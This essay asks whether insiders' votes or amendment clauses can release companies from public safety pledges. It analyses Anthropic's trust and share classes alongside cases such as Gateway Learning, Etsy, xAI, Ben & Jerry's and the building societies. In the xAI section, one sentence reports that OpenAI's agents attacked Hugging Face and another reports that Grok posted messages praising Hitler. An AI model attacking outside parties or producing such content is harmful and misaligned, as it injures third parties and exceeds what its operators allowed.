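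The letter was good evidence that the staff wanted Altman back and that OpenAI might collapse if they left, but weak evidence about safety. Employees who liked their chief executive, hoped to sell their shares and saw their colleagues signing would probably have signed whether or not the board had good reason to worry. The letter should therefore have barely changed an outsider's view of the danger, though the board may still have been wrong.

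### The people who have already left

A vote of current employees also leaves out everyone who resigned before it. Suppose that 60 of the chemical company's 200 employees think the higher pressure would be too dangerous. Over two years they all leave, and the company replaces them with people who have heard about the plan and don't mind it. A vote would have shown 70% in favour at the start and would show 100% now, even though nobody has changed their mind and the reactor is just as dangerous.

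The same thing can happen among investors. In the model of Broccardo and colleagues, socially responsible owners do much more good by staying and voting than by selling, partly because less scrupulous investors buy their shares. The paper cites a newspaper report that hedge funds had been buying the oil shares that responsible investors sold. An owner who sells in protest hands her vote to someone less likely to share her concern, so the next vote looks closer to unanimous.

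People who leave, like Jacob Coxon at Anthropic and the former OpenAI employees who opposed its restructuring, aren't counted in any later poll of staff. Departures aren't neutral evidence either, since some people leave with a grudge and most resignations have nothing to do with safety. But it's hard to attribute an objection to self-interest when someone gave up a good salary to make it, whereas a colleague who stays and votes for a profitable change gives up nothing.

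Selection can also work in the outsiders' favour. An organisation founded to protect people tends to attract employees who worry about those people, so their agreement to relax a safeguard should count for more than a random group's. This is probably truer of the first 50 employees than of the next 1,000, many of whom will have come for the pay or the interesting work.

The town could learn much more from the insiders' individual risk estimates than from their vote. It could ask each engineer separately, before any meeting, how likely she thinks a deadly leak would be at the higher pressure, and promise to keep her name secret. It could ask engineers who left in the past five years the same question. If one engineer who would gain $95,000 a year from the change answered "1 in 1,000", the residents should worry, even if the other 209 insiders had voted to go ahead.

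## Whether a right to amend, published in advance, answers outsiders' complaint

The 210 votes may give the town little evidence about its safety, but the chemical company could have a simpler defence. Suppose its pledge had always allowed the employees and investors to change the pressure limit by a unanimous vote. The company could then argue that it promised the residents the limit only until such a vote, and that changing it after the vote broke no promise.

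Many ordinary commitments include a right to amend, a clause that lets named people change the commitment later. A gym that publishes its hours as "subject to change" doesn't wrong its members when it starts closing at nine. Pointing to such a clause is a better defence than claiming that insiders can release the company from its promise to the town, because the company doesn't need a release if the clause was part of what it promised.

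The defence covers only the pledge, though. The company can't use the clause to exempt itself from any separate claim the residents have against being endangered, just as a driver doesn't gain the right to speed past a school by putting a notice on his car. Even for the pledge, the defence depends on whether the residents knew about the clause, what they did because of the pledge, and how much the pledge still committed the company to do given the clause.

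### What the residents knew

Suppose the sign at the town boundary says the reactor will never exceed the limit, while the amendment clause is on page 40 of the operating manual. A resident who has read only the sign has received an unqualified promise. On Scanlon's account, the company owes people what it deliberately led them to expect, and it led her to expect a permanent limit. A chief executive who said "never" at the town meeting can't cite the amendment clause ten years later to justify abandoning that limit.

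Printing the clause on the sign would help, but the company could still mislead residents about how likely it is to use the clause. For example, the chief executive might tell the meeting that the lawyers insisted on the clause and nobody expects to use it.

### What they did because of the pledge

Those odds affect what residents do to protect themselves. Suppose they could win a legal cap on the pressure by campaigning for it. If they think there is a 1% chance each year that the insiders will lift the limit for good, going without the cap adds about 1.6 expected deaths over ten years. If they think the chance is 20% a year, it adds about 19. They might reasonably skip the campaign in the first case but not in the second. A company that privately expects to use the clause soon, but lets residents treat it as a formality, leads them to give up a protection they would otherwise have had.

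A company is in a much stronger position if it is honest about how likely it is to change the limit. The American contract rule that protects beneficiaries who rely on a promise requires their reliance to be justified, which is harder to show if the company told them plainly not to count on the limit.

It is hard to prove that the general public relied on a company's safety pledge, since few legislators will say they dropped a bill because the company seemed to be governing itself well. It is easier to identify a researcher who chose an employer for its safety commitments. But the public's reliance probably matters more, because a law would have protected everyone. If the company cites its pledge as a reason not to legislate, it is inviting the public to rely on the pledge, and it can't easily invoke its right to amend the pledge afterwards.

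A delay would solve part of this problem. If the town needs three years to get a legal cap, the clause could bar any change from taking effect until three years after the vote. The residents could then replace the protection before they lost it.

### How much of a commitment is left

The more freely a clause lets the company change its limit, the better it defends the company against the charge of breaking a promise, but the less the company promised in the first place. If the company can change the limit whenever it likes, it has promised nothing, just as "I'll drive you home unless I decide not to" isn't a promise.

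An amendment clause doesn't always make a commitment worthless, however. Much depends on who has to agree to a change and what they stand to gain. If only the insiders who would share the profit have to agree, the limit will probably last until they want the money. If the town's doctor, who gets nothing, also has to agree, the residents can rely on the limit for as long as she is willing to refuse. Even a very loose clause constrains the company somewhat, because it still has to follow the procedure it described and can't raise the pressure secretly and hold the vote later.

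### Gateway Learning's privacy promise

American regulators dealt with a similar clause in 2004. Gateway Learning sold educational products under the name Hooked on Phonics. Parents who bought them online gave the company their names, addresses and phone numbers, and their children's ages and sex. In its privacy policy, Gateway promised not to rent this information to anyone without the customer's explicit consent. It also said it would announce any material change to the policy on its website or by email, and that customers could then opt out.

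According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Gateway Learning Corp., Complaint* (2004), the company started renting the data to marketers in April 2003, while the old promise was still in force. In June it posted a new policy that allowed the rentals, but did not tell customers about the change. It kept renting out data it had collected under the old policy, and earned about $4,608 from the rentals before it stopped.

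The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, accused Gateway of deceiving customers by renting the data and by failing to give the promised notice. It separately charged that applying the new policy to old data was unfair because it was likely to cause customers substantial harm that they couldn't reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighed.

Gateway settled. Howard Beales, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said, "You can change the rules but not after the game has been played." The FTC's *In the Matter of Gateway Learning Corp., Decision and Order* (2004) barred Gateway from sharing the old data without the opt-in consent "of the consumers to whom such personal information relates". Neither a unanimous vote of Gateway's employees and shareholders nor the customers' silence would have been enough, although Gateway's own clause had treated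 silence as agreement. The same rule applied to any later material change in the policy, but Gateway could set new terms for data it had not yet collected.

The Gateway case is useful but limited evidence against the company's defence. Gateway admitted no violation, and no court ruled on the charges. Gateway had also ignored its own clause, so the case doesn't show what the FTC would have done to a company that gave proper notice and let people opt out. The FTC may have demanded opt-in consent partly because of Gateway's conduct. Still, it plainly didn't accept that a clause about future changes let a company apply new terms to everything it already held.

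Beales's rule is harder to apply to a reactor. Gateway could sort its data by date and treat the older records differently, but a reactor runs at the same pressure for earlier residents and newcomers. To follow the rule, the chemical company would have to keep the limit until the earlier residents released the company from it. Gateway also had to hand over its $4,608 to the US Treasury, and the chemical company could pay back any discount the council gave it on its site. But it couldn't restore the chance the town had during those years to win a legal cap.

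### Anthropic's trust as its lawyers designed it

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a harder test, because its designers thought carefully about amendment and described their solution publicly. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who worked on the original 2023 design as the company's outside counsel, explained it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust held a special class of stock, Class T, that let its five trustees elect one of the company's five directors at first, then two, and eventually a majority of three.

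The trust serves a purpose rather than particular beneficiaries, and that purpose mirrors the company's, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit while also pursuing profit. Under the trust agreement, the company can enforce the trust, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough. Morley and colleagues mention no such right for the people whom unsafe AI might harm, so they seem even worse placed than a charity's beneficiaries, who at least have an attorney general to act for them.

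The design allowed three ways to make amendments that could materially alter the trust or its rights. The trustees could agree on an amendment with the stockholders, or with the directors until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board. A supermajority of stockholders could also amend the trust without the trustees' consent. The lawyers called this last route "a kind of failsafe against the actions of the Voting Trustees" and said it safeguarded stockholders' interests.

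There is a sensible reason to have a failsafe. The company chose the first trustees, but trustees now choose their own successors, and a body like that can become foolish or corrupt with nobody outside it able to intervene. Turgot made much the same complaint about foundations in 1757. But it is odd to give stockholders the power to intervene, because the trust is supposed to keep the company from putting profit ahead of its mission. If the trustees' directors held back a lucrative model because it was dangerous, the stockholders would lose money, and enough of them acting together could remove the obstacle.

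The lawyers partly dealt with this by making the required supermajority grow over time, because they reasoned that commitment matters more as the technology becomes more powerful. That is a good principle, and the opposite of the usual practice of weakening a safeguard when it becomes expensive. But their article doesn't give the percentages, so an outsider could learn from it that stockholders could bypass the trustees, but not how hard that would be.

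### Five classes of stock

Anthropic reorganised its voting rights when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed that October, describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | None |
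| F | An entity owned by the seven founders, the Founder LLC | General stockholder matters, with 50.1% of the vote | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | "certain limited matters" | None |
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | General stockholder matters, with the remaining 49.9% | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |

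The founders decide by majority how to vote their single Class F share, so any four who agree can decide almost any general vote. If they can't reach a majority, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as those of Class A holders, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The share disappears once the LLC has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

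For outsiders, the advantage of this arrangement over the 2023 design is that investors who only want higher profits can't win a general vote against the founders, however many Class A shares they buy. Amazon and Google, two of the largest outside owners, don't vote on general matters at all. The disadvantage is that a great deal now depends on four people. The founders may well be "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", but that justification comes from their own company, as quoted in a Reuters report carried by Ya Libnan, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026).

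In September, Anthropic was asking its shareholders to approve a new arrangement giving its founders voting control, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Shareholders were the proper group to ask under company law, but as in the reactor vote, most of the people the mission is meant to protect were left out.

### The seventh director

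The trust elects four of the board's seven directors, which gives it a majority of one. The general vote, which the founders control, elects the other three, two of whom are Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president.

That majority may not be secure. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports from the final prospectus that filling one of the trust's four seats requires an additional approval. Whoever holds that approval can't pick the director but might be able to keep the seat empty, which would leave three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen mainly by the founders.

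A vacancy is plausible, since one of the trust's four seats was empty in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an analysis of the charter then in force. That charter let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties on the board as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest. If the public company kept that rule, a vacancy in the seventh seat would give him the deciding vote in any dispute that split the board along these lines.

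The directors the trustees choose might not vote as a bloc. The trustees don't instruct them, and in the prospectus Anthropic says the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, as *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out. To stop a dangerous release, the trustees would have to persuade their directors or replace them.

### What founders and employees can override

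One of Mowshowitz's main findings from his close reading of the prospectus is that Anthropic's founders, "with the employees", can overrule the trust. If he is right, insiders' consent can remove the main structural protection that Anthropic offers outsiders. In his summary, he doesn't say which decisions they can overrule or how large the employees' vote has to be.

The cover of the prospectus supports a narrower claim. It says that Class E stock votes on limited matters and that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove its directors, which leaves room for exceptions. It doesn't say that founders and employees may overrule the trustees. Other descriptions of the employees' role differ. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported before the filing that their stock would provide tie-breaking votes on some issues,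 while Popular AI describes it as voting on "specified protections".

The same rule could both protect the trust and let insiders override it. Suppose the founders can set the trust aside only if the employees agree. The employees can then stop the founders from acting alone, but the two groups can still set the trust aside together. How much outsiders should rely on this protection depends on whether the employees would ever refuse.

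A high threshold would help less than it might seem. OpenAI's staff would have met even a 90% threshold in November 2023, when about 97% of them signed the letter demanding Altman's return. Employees are most likely to unite behind their founders in a crisis, when a trust might have the most reason to resist. Class E stock pays nothing, but employees who also own ordinary shares would profit if the company released a lucrative model.

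The founders' new share also affects any failsafe that still depends on the general stockholder vote. The other voters can't reach even a bare majority without the founders. If the founders join them, a two-thirds majority would need only about a third of the Class A votes, some of which the founders own, so it would be fairly easy to assemble. An 85% majority would need about 70% of the Class A votes, which would be quite hard. An outsider who doesn't know the threshold therefore can't tell how much the trust protects her.

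Stokel-Walker (2026) emphasises in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the structure is hard to change, because doing so needs substantial agreement from a variety of parties. That counts in the company's favour, since a commitment is stronger when several groups must agree to change it than when a board vote is enough, as it was for dropping the commitment to pause. But requiring more insiders to agree helps outsiders only if some of those insiders have a reason to refuse.

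### The case for staying flexible

Anthropic's best argument for keeping a way to amend the trust is that nobody has governed a company like this before. Its lawyers called the trust "a kind of modest experiment", and people who run an experiment need to be able to correct it. The trustees might misunderstand the technology, or somebody hostile to the mission might gain control of their Class T stock. Anthropic says in its prospectus that its provisions for such events "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Even if someone not bound by the mission held that stock, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose.

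The purpose itself has changed before. Willison (2026) compared the company's charters and found that in 2021 its purpose was to develop AI for "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", while later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit. This change probably didn't hurt outsiders, and people not yet born may even have gained from the words "long term". It is a fair example of why a company might want to amend a founding text, but it also means that outsiders can't count on the purpose to stay fixed even if other commitments change.

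Flexibility has helped the trust in one respect. The trust was originally due to elect three of five directors, and it now elects four of seven. Its share of the board is slightly smaller, but Anthropic could have used its stock market listing to end the trust's majority and didn't.

### The case against

Critics have doubts about the trustees and about how much outsiders know. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the structure was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or raise questions about the trustees' independence. The current trustees must also notify the board's nominating committee, which includes Daniela Amodei, before appointing new trustees. This gives the founders a chance to object early, but not a veto.

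The trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". If he is right, the trustees might miss a dangerous model even if they are excellent at spotting conflicts of interest.

The complaint about secrecy bears more directly on Anthropic's right to amend. The charter that loops examined in October 2026 had no provision letting other shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes. An outsider who read only the charter would have thought the trust was very secure. But Anthropic's lawyers had described a stockholder override three years earlier, so loops inferred that it was in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not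 published. The company also had not published a separate voting agreement, which might restrict how the trust chooses directors.

On October 22, four days before Anthropic filed its prospectus, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the trust's terms as undisclosed. For about three years, outsiders had known that stockholders could override the trustees but had been unable to read the agreement governing the trust.

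This weakens the company's defence considerably, because someone who trusted Anthropic for its unusual structure can't have accepted amendment terms that the company kept private. At most, she accepted that the structure might change somehow. According to Morley and colleagues, the founders acknowledged that laws and norms did not yet restrain AI companies as they restrain the makers of other powerful technologies, so the public had little else to rely on. If Anthropic had published the agreement in 2023, a legislator could have looked up the threshold and judged whether the public needed a law or the trust was a reason to wait.

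## What happened when companies with a public purpose changed course

If Anthropic's trust failed, the company would still be a public benefit corporation, and its directors would still have to consider the people its technology might harm. It is uncertain how much this duty would protect them. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, as saying that "the real test emerges" when the public benefit becomes costly. The listed companies that already have this status, such as the eyewear seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are much smaller than Anthropic and OpenAI. Other organisations with a public purpose have changed course, but most of them sold things like crafts, ice cream and mortgages.

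### What Delaware asks of directors

Section 365 of Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors to balance owners' returns, the interests of people the company affects and the stated public benefit. If the chemical company were a public benefit corporation, its directors would have to consider the 50,000 residents before lifting the pressure limit.

But the directors wouldn't owe this duty to the residents. Under the same section, a director has no duty to anyone merely because that person would gain from the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. In Hohfeld's terms, the residents have no claim, even though the duty concerns them. They are like the aged mother in Hart's example, who depends on a promise that only someone else can waive or enforce.

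The duty is also easy to satisfy. A director's decision only has to be informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Some sensible people would approve the higher pressure, since the profit exceeds the harm if preventing a death is valued at $5 million. The residents might do better to argue that sharing in the profit kept the directors from being disinterested. But under the statute, owning the company's stock isn't in itself a conflict of interest unless it would be one in an ordinary corporation.

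*Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) describes the first written ruling on directors' fiduciary duties when control of a public benefit corporation changes hands. In early 2025 MPower Financing, a student-loan company with public benefit status, was short of cash. A committee of independent directors accepted a rescue that let two of the company's lenders raise their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%, and other stockholders sued. Directors who sell control of an ordinary Delaware company must seek the best price for its stockholders. In July 2026 the Court of Chancery held that this rule doesn't apply to public benefit corporations, because their directors must weigh other interests too. It dismissed the suit because the stockholders had conceded that the committee was disinterested.

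This ruling helps a board that wants to protect outsiders. Ortutay quotes the law professor Stavros Gadinis, who thinks Twitter's directors had to accept Elon Musk's high offer in 2022 even if they believed he was the wrong owner. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than the price. But the same leniency protects directors who sell to a buyer with no interest in the mission. The stockholders in the MPower case complained only about the search for a better deal for themselves and didn't ask whether the committee had given enough weight to students.

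### Stockholders enforce the purpose and can end it

Only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue to enforce the duty to balance. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. If the chemical company were listed, the residents could put in $40 each and buy $2 million of its stock. They would have to become insiders to sue, and they would probably still lose, because directors can easily satisfy the test.

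The company has to report on how well it serves the public benefit at least once every two years, but only to its stockholders. The statute doesn't require it to publish the report, though its certificate or bylaws can.

Stockholders can also vote to give up a company's status as a public benefit corporation. Until 2020, this required two-thirds of the outstanding voting stock, according to JD Supra, as did becoming one. Sullivan & Cromwell (2020) report that Delaware then lowered both requirements to a majority of outstanding shares. Owners of just over a third of the stock could once block a company from dropping its public purpose, but now it takes half.

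The law firm WSGR describes the 2020 change as part of a trend towards making the status easier to adopt. That aim is reasonable and fits the argument that strict rules deter pledges. The town loses nothing when a company takes on a duty to consider it, so there is little reason to ask for its agreement. But dropping the duty removes whatever protection it gave the town. Delaware now sets the same threshold for both decisions and counts only stockholders' votes. A charity's directors, by contrast, may need a court's approval to change its purpose.

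A company can make its public-purpose status harder to end by writing a higher voting threshold into its certificate. If it doesn't, outsiders should assume that a bare majority of the owners can end that status.

### Etsy lets a certificate lapse

People often confuse public benefit corporations with B Corps. A B Corp has earned a private certificate from B Lab, a nonprofit that assesses how the company treats its workers, customers, community and environment. The company has to renew the certificate periodically. Delaware grants public benefit status without any such assessment. A company needs a stockholder vote to give up that legal status, but its managers can let a B Corp certificate lapse without one.

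Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade and vintage goods, became a certified B Corp in 2012 and sold shares to the public in 2015. To keep its certificate, it had to become a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. By 2017 investors were pressing it to cut costs. The board replaced the chief executive that May, and the company cut more than 200 jobs. In November it announced that it wouldn't convert and would let the certificate lapse. Its new chief executive, Josh Silverman, said conversion was complicated and untested for a company already listed.

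He had a point, because conversion would have needed the approval of two-thirds of all Etsy's outstanding stock, and shareholders who didn't vote would have counted against it. But Etsy never asked shareholders to vote on it. The sellers, whose livelihoods depended on the site, didn't get a vote either.

Etsy raised its fee on each sale from 3.5% to 5% in 2018 and to 6.5% in 2022, when thousands of sellers went on strike. In 2019 it also began paying to offset the carbon emissions from its deliveries. Its share price rose more than tenfold in about three years after it announced it would give up its B Corp certificate. Etsy might have made the same decisions with the certificate, since B Lab doesn't set a marketplace's fees. So the case is good evidence that managers can easily drop a certificate, but not that doing so hurt anyone.

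### xAI leaves without an announcement

Musk's AI company, xAI, incorporated in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation. The Decoder reported that the company's stated purpose was to have a "material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". Nevada law required xAI to have an outsider assess its impact each year and to publish a report.

By May 2024 xAI had given up its status as a public benefit corporation. That year Musk was also accusing OpenAI of abandoning its public purpose. xAI didn't announce the change, which became widely known only in August 2025, when CNBC reported it from Nevada's records. Three months earlier, Fortune (2025) still listed xAI among AI companies that had chosen to be public benefit corporations.

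The owners had the legal power to make the change, but outsiders can't try to replace a protection if they don't know it is gone. For example, a legislator who believed in early 2025 that xAI still had to publish an assessment might have thought a new reporting law less urgent.

In July 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, posted messages praising Hitler, and the company apologised a few days later. In the meantime it had released a more powerful model without the usual report on its safety tests, and researchers at rival laboratories publicly criticised it. Keeping its earlier status, with a vague duty to society as a whole, would probably not have prevented either event. OpenAI was a public benefit corporation when its agents attacked Hugging Face. The clearer loss was the yearly report, which outsiders could have checked.

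### Ben & Jerry's and its independent board

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield started their ice cream company in Vermont in 1978 and gave it a social mission. In April 2000, Unilever (2000) announced that the company's board had approved its $326 million offer. *The Truth About Ben & Jerry's* (2012) disputes the popular story that corporate law forced the directors to sell against the founders' wishes. If the law had forced the directors to sell, their agreement would be little evidence of what insiders choose when they are free.

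The sellers did get unusual terms. The merger agreement created an independent board to look after the social mission and required Unilever to fund a charitable foundation under an annual formula. Two directors could also sue Unilever, at Unilever's expense, if it broke the agreement, Food Online (2000) reported. The right to sue mattered because Unilever had made its promises to Ben & Jerry's and then bought the company. Without an independent enforcer, Unilever would have controlled the company that could release it from those promises.

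The arrangement seems to have worked for about twenty years. The foundation gave money to Migrant Justice, a farmworkers' group, while the group was considering a boycott of Ben & Jerry's. The company responded by setting up a human rights programme designed by farmworkers, according to the foundation's statement in Vermont Business Magazine's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation suspends operations after funding cutoff by Unilever/Magnum* (2026). The foundation has an interest in telling the story this way, but few companies would fund a group considering a boycott against them.

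Relations between Ben & Jerry's and Unilever broke down in 2021, after Ben & Jerry's announced it would end sales in the West Bank because of the Israeli occupation. In November 2024 Ben & Jerry's sued Unilever, accusing it of censoring statements about Gaza and other subjects. Unilever denied the accusation. In 2025 Unilever moved the brand into a new company, Magnum.

Under section 6.14 of the merger agreement, Unilever can't remove an independent director unless a majority of the independent directors ask for it in writing, according to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Refutation of Allegations Against A Mittal and Foundation* (2026). Magnum instead introduced a nine-year term limit and applied it to past service, which ended the terms of three directors, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal. By late January 2026, six of the eight directors had gone, and the remaining two had links to Magnum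 or Unilever, Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported. If Magnum's rule is valid, Magnum can change who guards the mission without changing the mission's wording. The founders of Anthropic may have some of this power too, since Ortutay reports that they will probably control a committee whose consent the trust needs to fill one of its seats.

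The independent directors and the foundation went to court, but in August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed most of their case. Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports that he held the merger agreement gave neither of them a right to sue on the company's behalf, including over the appointment and removal of directors. In the Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Opposition to TMICC Motion to Dismiss* (2026), they had argued that this reading would negate the board's express task of safeguarding the brand and preserving its mission. The right to sue that had sounded like a guarantee in 2000 turned out to be much narrower, though Castel did let the directors challenge the new eligibility rules, so they may still win on term limits.

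Magnum says an audit found that the foundation had given money to organisations where its trustees held senior positions, some of them paid. In counterclaims filed in September, it accused Mittal of abusive behaviour, appointing friends to the board, and steering about $350,000 from the foundation to a nonprofit she had founded. Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026) reported that her lawyer called the allegations part of a campaign to intimidate her over her support for Palestinian rights. No court has decided who is right. If Magnum is, the episode supports the view of Anthropic's lawyers that guardians need to be checked too, though it would be better if the company they were supposed to restrain weren't the one checking them.

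*Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026) reports that in late August the company named three new independent directors, whose experience includes civil rights, economic equity and free speech. In Wells-Spackman's *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch* (2026), Cohen says the company added them improperly, while a spokesperson says the appointments give it the governance the merger agreement calls for. The new directors may stubbornly defend the mission. But if they approve whatever Magnum does next, their approval will be weak evidence that the mission is safe, because the directors most likely to object are already gone.

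Alfred (2026) reported in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says it will shut down amid legal dispute* that the foundation plans to suspend its work at the end of 2026 unless it wins in court, which puts about $600,000 a year for Vermont organisations at risk. Magnum says it will keep funding a grant-making foundation and has signalled that it intends to replace the existing one. The grant recipients have had no vote on these decisions.

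### Windfalls from the building societies

A British building society takes deposits and lends money for homes. Its savers and borrowers own it, and it keeps its surplus as reserves. The largest, the Halifax, opened in 1853. By the 1990s, most of its reserves had come from the business of members who had since died or moved their money elsewhere.

A 1986 law allowed building societies to become banks with the approval of at least three-quarters of the savers who voted and a majority of the borrowers who voted. Members who approved would receive shares in the new bank. The Halifax converted in 1997 after an overwhelming vote, and more than seven million people received shares worth over £2,000 each on average. The Woolwich, the Alliance & Leicester and Northern Rock converted in the same year. People known as carpetbaggers opened accounts at other societies in the hope of a windfall.

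This is closer to the reactor vote than any of the corporate cases is. The members' consent was real, and the law required it. But they divided among themselves a fund that earlier members had left and future savers could have used. Jefferson's principle doesn't support them, even though they were the living generation, because usufruct lets the holder use property and keep what it produces, but not sell the property itself.

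None of the societies that converted survives as an independent bank. Barclays bought the Woolwich in 2000, and the Spanish bank Santander bought Abbey National in 2004 and the Alliance & Leicester in 2008. The Halifax merged with the Bank of Scotland to form HBOS, which Lloyds and the government rescued during the financial crisis. Northern Rock suffered a run in 2007, and the government nationalised it in February 2008 after lending it about £27 billion. The government nationalised Bradford & Bingley's mortgage business later that year. Taxpayers, who had no vote in the conversions, carried much of the risk.

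Conversion was not the only cause. Ordinary banks failed too, and so did the Dunfermline, which was still a building society. HBOS lost heavily on loans to businesses, many of them made by the old Bank of Scotland side. But conversion did make some risks easier to take. Northern Rock grew very fast by borrowing in financial markets. The law limits how much of a building society's funding can come from sources other than its members' savings, so by converting, Northern Rock escaped a rule that might have saved it.

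Nationwide, the largest society that didn't convert, defended itself by requiring new members from November 1997 to assign any future windfall to charity. They could still vote to convert, but they wouldn't be paid for it. In the model of Broccardo and colleagues, this is like shrinking each voter's share almost to nothing, so that she can judge the change by its effect on everyone else. The chemical company could do the same by having its insiders sign away, before they voted, any profit from lifting the limit. Their agreement would then be much better evidence about the danger, but it still wouldn't waive the residents' claims.

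### Veeva adopts a public purpose

In January 2021 the shareholders of Veeva Systems, which makes software for drug companies, voted to turn it into a public benefit corporation. About 99% of the votes cast were in favour, and Veeva became the first listed company to make the change. Its stated purpose is to help make the industries it serves more productive and to create good jobs.

Veeva didn't ask its customers, or the patients who take those customers' drugs, to approve the change. It is hard to see why it should have, since they lost nothing. Shareholders who voted against the change had the best ground for complaint, because directors could now give up some of the shareholders' profit for other people's benefit. But these shareholders had bought shares in a company whose charter its owners could amend.

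The near-unanimous vote may reflect how little Veeva's shareholders expected the new purpose to cost, since drug companies that become more productive buy more software. The vote shows that investors will accept a public purpose that fits the business, but not that they would keep one that cost them $20 million a year. If they change their minds, holders of a majority of the voting stock can return Veeva to its old status.

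### What five cases can show

| Case | Who agreed | Who was not asked | What changed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Etsy, 2017 | Management | Shareholders and sellers | The B Corp certificate lapsed | Higher fees, carbon offsets and a much higher share price |
| xAI, 2024 | The owners | The public, who weren't told | Benefit-corporation status ended | No further duty to publish a yearly assessment |
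| Ben & Jerry's, 2025–26 | The parent company | The outgoing independent directors and grant recipients | Most of the independent board and the foundation's funding | Lawsuits, three new directors and a foundation about to suspend its work |
| Building societies, 1989–2000 | Members who voted | Past and future members, and taxpayers | Ownership by savers and borrowers | Windfalls, then takeovers and some costly failures |
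| Veeva, 2021 | Shareholders | Customers and patients | The company adopted a public purpose | It is still a public benefit corporation |

These cases are famous because something about them was surprising or went wrong. Journalists rarely cover a company that considers dropping its public purpose and decides not to. Most departures also go unnoticed. If there were 5,000 benefit corporations and 2% gave up the status each year, most people would hear about at most one of the 100 departures. There doesn't seem to be a systematic study of companies that gave up the status. It would be hard to do, because many of them are private and, like xAI, can leave behind little more than an amended document in a state office.

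The cases are also only loosely related to safety. Etsy's certificate covered how it treated people and the environment in general, and Ben & Jerry's mission was largely about political causes. The cases are better evidence of how insiders can remove a commitment than of how often they do it or how much harm it causes. For example, the Ben & Jerry's case shows that a parent company can replace most of a protective board while the board's formal powers stay in place, but one case can't show that this is typical.

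Even a large study might miss the harm that matters most. Suppose ten companies like the chemical company lifted their pressure limits, and researchers followed them for ten years. If each plant had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a deadly leak each year, there is about a 90% chance that the researchers would see no leak. They would probably report that the companies had become more profitable and that nobody had died, even though the expected death toll across the ten towns over that time was about 300.
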